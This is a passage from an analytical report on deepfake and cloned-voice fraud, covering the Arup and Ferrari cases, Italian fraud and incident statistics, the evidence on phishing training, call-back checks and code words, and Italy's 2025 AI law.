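In March 2019, the head of a British energy company took a call from someone he believed was his boss, the chief executive of its German parent company. The caller told him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within an hour, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). Sophos, a security firm, reports that the company's insurer, Euler Hermes, told the newspaper the executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the "melody" of his voice. He paid, and the criminals then contacted him again, according to Munich Re's *DeepFake voice generation software presents a new frontier for fraudsters*.

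People often call this the first known fraud to use an AI-generated imitation of an executive's voice. The evidence is the insurer's belief, reported as such in Packet Storm's *Forget email*, that the caller used commercial voice software. The insurer did not name the company, so outsiders cannot easily check this.

The Hong Kong case of January 2024 involved far more money and a more elaborate deception. An employee in the local office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the company's UK office. He suspected phishing, but put his doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, an American television station. Police said the supposed colleagues were all deepfakes.

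Fortune (2024) reported that the employee sent HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, in 15 transfers. The money was gone by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The employee had been right to doubt the email, but he changed his mind because he treated the video call as a check on it, and the criminals had arranged the call too.

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received messages and calls from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. According to The Drive, the impostor wanted to discuss a confidential deal related to China that required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO* reports that the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed slight inconsistencies in its tone.

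According to Fortune, the executive said, "Sorry, Benedetto, but I need to identify you," and asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

The fake Vigna had a convincing accent and a believable story. The criminals could have drawn much of both from public recordings and news about Ferrari. The book recommendation was private and recent, so they could not have prepared for a question about it unless they had access to the two men's conversations. A question about Vigna's career would have been much easier to answer.

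The British executive and the Arup employee both heard someone they thought they knew, and neither is reported to have asked that kind of question. The Ferrari executive may have been more alert because the voice was slightly off, and a better clone might have given him less reason to ask. Three cases are too few to show how often such frauds succeed, especially since companies have little reason to publicise their losses or near misses.

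### Online fraud and CEO fraud in Italy

The Postal Police handled 27,619 cases of online fraud in 2025 and investigated more than 4,500 people. Criminals took €275.5 million in these cases. The figures come from the 2026 report by Clusit, Italy's information security association, and appear in *Attacchi cyber* (2026), an infographic from the consumer cooperative Unicoop Firenze. The infographic lists 425 cases of CEO fraud and BEC, or 1.5% of the total, and 2,261 of phishing. Online shopping scams (8,794 cases) and fake online trading (5,967) were more common.

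Losses rose by about 20% from 2024 to 2025 when computer fraud is counted in both years. ANSA's *Scams totalling 182 mn euros reported in 2024* (2025) gives 18,714 cases and €181 million for 2024, but the police counted another €48 million of computer fraud separately that year, as Business24 reported. Consumerismo (2026), a consumer association, adds the two amounts together and gets €229.1 million. The 2025 total appears to include computer fraud, so the 52% increase obtained by using only the €181 million is probably too high.

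None of the categories separates cases that involved AI, so the figures cannot show whether AI caused any of the increase. A CEO fraud counts among the 425 whether it used an ordinary email or a cloned voice, and the infographic does not give the amount of money involved in those cases. Fake online trading, a different kind of fraud, accounted for 80% of losses in 2024, according to Unicoop Firenze (2025). Some of those schemes use deepfake adverts like the ones with Fabio Panetta, but the figures do not show how many.

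Other Italian figures don't isolate AI's effect either. Disputes over fraudulent payments brought to the Bank of Italy's banking ombudsman rose by 21% in 2025, with phishing, vishing and spoofing among the most frequent complaints, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. The ACN recorded 77% more phishing campaigns in the first half of 2025 than in the same period of 2024, according to CSIRT Regione Campania, the regional cybersecurity team. Cheaper AI-written emails could have contributed to both increases, but so could better reporting or more criminals using old methods.

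The Postal Police saw a marked increase in 2025 in scams that used deepfakes to impersonate executives, relatives and other trusted people, according to Fortuna's (2026) summary of their annual report. Investigators see the cases first-hand, so their impression deserves some weight, but the summary doesn't give the number of such scams for 2025 or the year before.

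## What Ciardi recommends and how well the defences work

Ciardi recommends better training, more incident reporting, investment in technology, adaptable regulation and a division of responsibility between institutions and individuals. She made most of these recommendations in July 2026, at a conference in Rome and in an interview with Il Sole 24 Ore. She was speaking about cybersecurity in general, and only some of her remedies would help someone who answers a call from a cloned voice.

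### Her recommendations

At the Rome conference, Ciardi said the cyber threat had become existential. According to an Adnkronos report on the news site OlbiaNotizie, she said the ACN's work ranges from protecting health care, electricity, gas and water to training specialists, and that the agency is in regular contact with schools and universities to spread digital culture. The training chapter of the ACN's annual report on 2025 covers courses for public employees, school staff and students, awareness campaigns, and support for digital inclusion. The campaigns and the digital inclusion support are the most likely to reach pensioners who get calls from scammers posing as their grandsons.

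The agency wants people from the humanities as well as technicians, according to the headline of an August article on the news site Tuttoggi.info. But Vittorio Colao, who created the ACN as innovation minister in the Draghi government, thinks the field needs more engineers and computer scientists and somewhat fewer lawyers and economists (Pace, 2026, *Serve un'accelerazione, più ingegneri e meno giuristi per la sfida hacker*). He also complained that Italians specialise in certifications of every kind and neglect the substance. He is probably right about protecting networks, but fraudsters exploit fear and obedience, so people who understand those may have more to offer against scams.

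Ciardi said that a country that invests in technology and takes on the challenge of AI can compete with authority in the world, but she did not name a sum. *Cybersicurezza e attacchi hacker, vertice al Viminale* (Cavalli, 2026) reports that the government promised monitoring and investment after a two-hour meeting on cyberattacks at the interior ministry in November, also without naming a sum.

She was firmer about regulation. "I don't believe in deregulation," she said in Rome, because AI is too pervasive and powerful to go without rules. She wants "agile and intelligent" regulation that contains extreme risks without holding back digital development. She did not propose any particular rule in the reported remarks.

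### What the ACN's 2026 figures count

Ciardi gives more data for reporting incidents than for her other recommendations. The ACN handled 2,171 incidents in the first half of 2026, 47% more than a year earlier. She attributed the rise mainly to NIS 2, the EU directive that requires organisations in important sectors to manage cyber risk and report serious incidents. In her view, problems that used to stay hidden were coming to light, and she told Il Sole 24 Ore that the increase did not mean the country's cybersecurity had deteriorated. The agency received 1,160 notifications, 310% more than before. Of these, 953 came from organisations subject to NIS 2, including 690 first-time notifications, and the other 207 were voluntary.

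The monthly data support her. The reporting duties took full effect in January 2026, and ACN's *Operational Summary gennaio 2026* (2026) shows that notifications rose by about 75% that month. "Events", the agency's broadest category, rose from 158 to 225, but incidents with a confirmed impact fell by 13%, to 39. If attacks had suddenly become more common or more damaging, confirmed incidents would probably have risen too.

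The 2,171 cases described as incidents in the interview are almost certainly events. According to ACN's *Operational Summary luglio 2026* (2026), July had 305 events and 188 confirmed incidents. At that rate, six months would produce only about 1,130 confirmed incidents.

Confirmed incidents have nevertheless increased sharply. There were 188 in July, compared with 346 in the whole first half of 2025, a figure Prensa Latina (2025) took from the agency's summary at the time. NIS 2 could explain this as well, since companies now have to disclose damage they might once have dealt with privately. The agency says the impact of incidents remains in line with the average of previous months. But the count depends on reports, and the reporting rules have changed, so it cannot rule out a real increase.

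Ransomware and DDoS attacks are a better test because the agency can learn of many of them without a report from the victim. Ransomware gangs often announce their victims, and activists boast of the websites they have taken down. Ransomware incidents fell from 206 to 181, and DDoS attacks fell by 32% to 407. Ciardi took these declines as a sign that defences were working. They fit her reading of the total, though the number of DDoS attacks also depends heavily on what activists are angry about.

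The 47% increase is uncertain. The agency first reported 1,549 attacks for the first half of 2025, which would make the increase 40%. It revises its data as new evidence arrives, so it may have since lowered that total. Some politicians have used the percentage in the way Ciardi warned against. According to Decode39, Stefania Craxi of the Forza Italia party wrote that Italy had registered a 47% increase in attacks.

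None of this measures scams against individuals. The agency's response team, CSIRT Italia, serves public administrations, telecoms companies and organisations covered by NIS 2 or by Italy's national security rules. A mother who sends money to a scammer imitating her daughter has no duty to notify the team, and a company that loses money to a cloned voice may have no technical incident to report.

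An agency's total depends heavily on what it counts. The *Rapporto semestrale 2025/I* (2025) from UFCS, Switzerland's federal cybersecurity office, records 35,727 reports in the first half of 2025, of which 58%, or about 20,700, concerned fraud. That is many times the ACN's total, though Switzerland is much smaller than Italy. The closest Italian equivalent is the Postal Police's count of online fraud.

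The ACN's figures do include some of the preparation for fraud. In July, phishing and compromised mailboxes were the main threats to manufacturers. A criminal who can read a company's mail can learn when it expects to pay a supplier, so an alert at that stage might prevent a CEO fraud weeks later.

### Awareness training

Training is meant to stop fraud by helping people recognise the first message or call as suspicious. Large trials of phishing training suggest that it usually has little effect.

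Grant Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital group. They randomly assigned employees to get either no training or one of several kinds of embedded training, which appears after an employee clicks. Trained employees failed the tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The researchers also found no significant link between having recently taken the compulsory annual course and resisting the emails.

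Most people spent less than a minute on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish an exercise may already be more careful. The subject of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while about 31% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. More than half the employees had clicked on at least one email by the end.

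An earlier 15-month experiment on more than 14,000 employees of a company produced a worse result. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) found that embedded training did not make employees more resilient and could even make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) examined the parts of such training separately and found that the benefit came from periodic reminders that phishing exists. Employees seldom read the lessons, and rewards did not improve their behaviour.

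These studies are evidence against the standard corporate course, but not against every kind of awareness effort. A short reminder takes little time, and a warning about a particular scam may work better than general advice, as it seems to have done with the businesspeople who recognised the false Crosetto because they had already heard the story. All three studies used email, so they do not show how a trained person would respond to a sobbing voice on the telephone.

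In the same research, Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports of suspicious emails allowed the company to detect new campaigns quickly. The workload was acceptable, and people kept reporting over long periods. One alert employee can protect hundreds of others this way, whereas training has to work on each of them. The experiment therefore supports Ciardi's recommendation on reporting better than her recommendation on training, although she was talking about organisations notifying the state and the researchers studied staff notifying their employer.

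### Checks during the call

A call-back check means ending a suspicious call or message and contacting the supposed caller through a number or channel already known to be genuine. The victim does not have to judge the voice, so the quality of the clone no longer matters. Number spoofing does not defeat the check either, because it does not divert calls to the real number.

The Crosetto fraud came to light through something close to a call-back check, when the minister's friend rang him about the secretary's request. The gang tried to control this step with other targets, giving EssilorLuxottica's managers a Belgian number that would have connected them to the gang again. A businessman without the minister's own number could have rung the ministry's switchboard.

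The check is harder for families. A student in a lecture may not answer, and a parent who cannot get through may become more frightened. Messaging instead is risky because criminals who have taken over a WhatsApp account can reply from it. Ringing a flatmate or another relative is safer.

A family code word lets relatives check a caller's identity during the call. The family agrees on a word that nobody has posted online, and anyone who asks for money in an emergency has to give it. This works like the Ferrari executive's question about a book, except that the family doesn't have to think of a question under pressure. A real grandchild who has just had an accident may forget the word, so after a wrong answer the family should call the grandchild back rather than refuse to help. The word is useless if the caller claims to be a police officer, as the gang arrested in Milan did.

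These two checks are supported mainly by reasoning and individual cases, not by field trials like those on phishing. The reasoning for call-backs is strong because they move the conversation to a channel the criminal usually does not control. However, a frightened or obedient person may not hang up. A company can make hanging up easier by telling staff in advance that nobody, including the chief executive, will punish them for calling back.

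Detection software tries to recognise artificial speech. False alarms are a serious problem because cloned voices make up a tiny share of all calls. Suppose one call in 10,000 uses a clone, and a detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real voices. In a million calls, it would catch 90 of the 100 clones but also flag about 10,000 genuine callers. Fewer than one alert in 100 would be right, so people would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

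A detector makes more sense for a bank that checks only unusual payment orders, because fraud is more common among them. But it could still give false reassurance. If a human impressionist played the false Crosetto, even a perfect detector would have classified the voice as human, and staff used to relying on the software, the habit Ciardi called automation bias, might have stopped asking questions.

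### Stopping the payment

A company that requires a second person to approve large payments can stop a fraud after the first person has believed it, provided the second person checks the order independently. At Fideuram the chairman told the finance director to proceed, so two senior people were involved, but an order from the chairman can look like confirmation in itself. A useful rule would require the second approver to contact the supposed source of the request through a known number, give the approver the authority to refuse, and apply to the chairman's orders too.

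People who manage their own money usually have no one else to approve their payments. Their bank can partly fill this role by delaying an unusual transfer or asking about it. Since October 2025, EU rules have required banks in the euro area to tell customers when a payee's name does not match the account. This check can expose a false supplier, but not a fraudster who gives the account holder's real name and invents a reason to pay that account. It also does not cover transfers to Hong Kong.

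Once the money has left, only a quick freeze can save it. Banks stopped Moratti's transfers in the Netherlands, but Fideuram's money was only partly frozen in time. The same EU rules oblige euro-area banks to offer instant transfers, which arrive within ten seconds, so criminals can begin moving the money on almost at once. A freeze also depends on the victim discovering the fraud, so a call-back after the payment is still worthwhile if made the same day.

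### Who should carry the burden

Awareness campaigns can seem to blame victims for crimes that banks, telephone companies and online platforms are better placed to prevent. Ciardi partly accepts this criticism. When Il Sole 24 Ore asked her about the employee whose click on a bad link endangers a whole company and perhaps its suppliers, she said that everyone has some responsibility but "the greatest share" lies with institutions and security professionals.

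The San Diego results support her order of priorities. When more than half of a workforce clicks a phishing link at least once in eight months, an employer's security cannot depend on nobody clicking. It probably cannot depend on staff recognising cloned voices either, because listeners in experiments often mistook a clone for the real person.

Ciardi did not say in the interview what the institutions' share should include, but one example is a rule from AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. Since August 2025 it has required operators to block calls from abroad that show a false Italian landline number, and since November 2025 those that show a false Italian mobile number. An earlier block might have hindered the gang that displayed a Rome number in the Crosetto calls. The rule does not stop callers who use genuine foreign numbers or operate from inside Italy.

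Institutions can also take on the cost of a fraud. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, which gives both a reason to look for suspicious payments. Critics of such schemes worry that customers will take less care if they expect a refund, but this applies less to parents who believe a child is in danger, since few of them are thinking about a refund.

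### Italy's 2025 AI law

Law 132 of 2025, Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 10 October that year. It made the ACN and the digital agency AgID the two national authorities for AI, and gave the ACN the job of supervising AI systems. Ciardi referred to this role in Rome when she called the ACN one of the country's reference agencies for AI.

The law also added article 612-quater to the criminal code, which makes it a crime to cause someone unjust harm by spreading, without their consent, images, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered. The material must be capable of deceiving people about whether it is genuine. The penalty is one to five years in prison. Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the injured person, but can act without one in some cases, such as when the target is a public authority and the offence relates to its functions.

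The offence would fit a case like the Panetta videos well, because someone published them and they imitated a real official without his consent. A private telephone call is harder to fit. The article covers handing over, publishing or otherwise spreading the false material, and courts may have to decide whether speaking to one person in a cloned voice counts. The wording also points to the person imitated as the victim, but in a call to a family, the parent loses the money.

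Ordinary fraud law avoids these difficulties. Under article 640 of the criminal code, fraud means using tricks or deception to mislead someone and make an unjust profit at another person's expense. The basic penalty is six months to three years in prison and a fine, and the penalties are higher for aggravated forms. A prosecutor does not have to prove how the criminals produced the voice, so the law already covered these scams before 2025.

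Law 132 also introduced an aggravating circumstance that can apply to fraud and other crimes. A judge can increase the sentence, normally by up to a third, if the offender used AI as an insidious means, or if its use hindered the victim's defence or made the consequences worse. This increase does require the prosecutor to prove that the criminals used AI, which is difficult without a recording or the software. The new provisions cannot apply to the Crosetto calls, which took place eight months before the law took effect, but the Fideuram fraud came afterwards.

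Famiglia Cristiana's *Voce e intelligenza artificiale, come difendersi dai deepfake* considers the deepfake rules alongside another form of protection, a sound trademark belonging to the prime minister, Giorgia Meloni. A trademark may help a public figure act against a company that exploits her voice, but it is little use against an anonymous caller. Longer prison sentences also deter few people who expect to stay abroad and out of reach, given the low risk of being caught that Ciardi described in Palermo.
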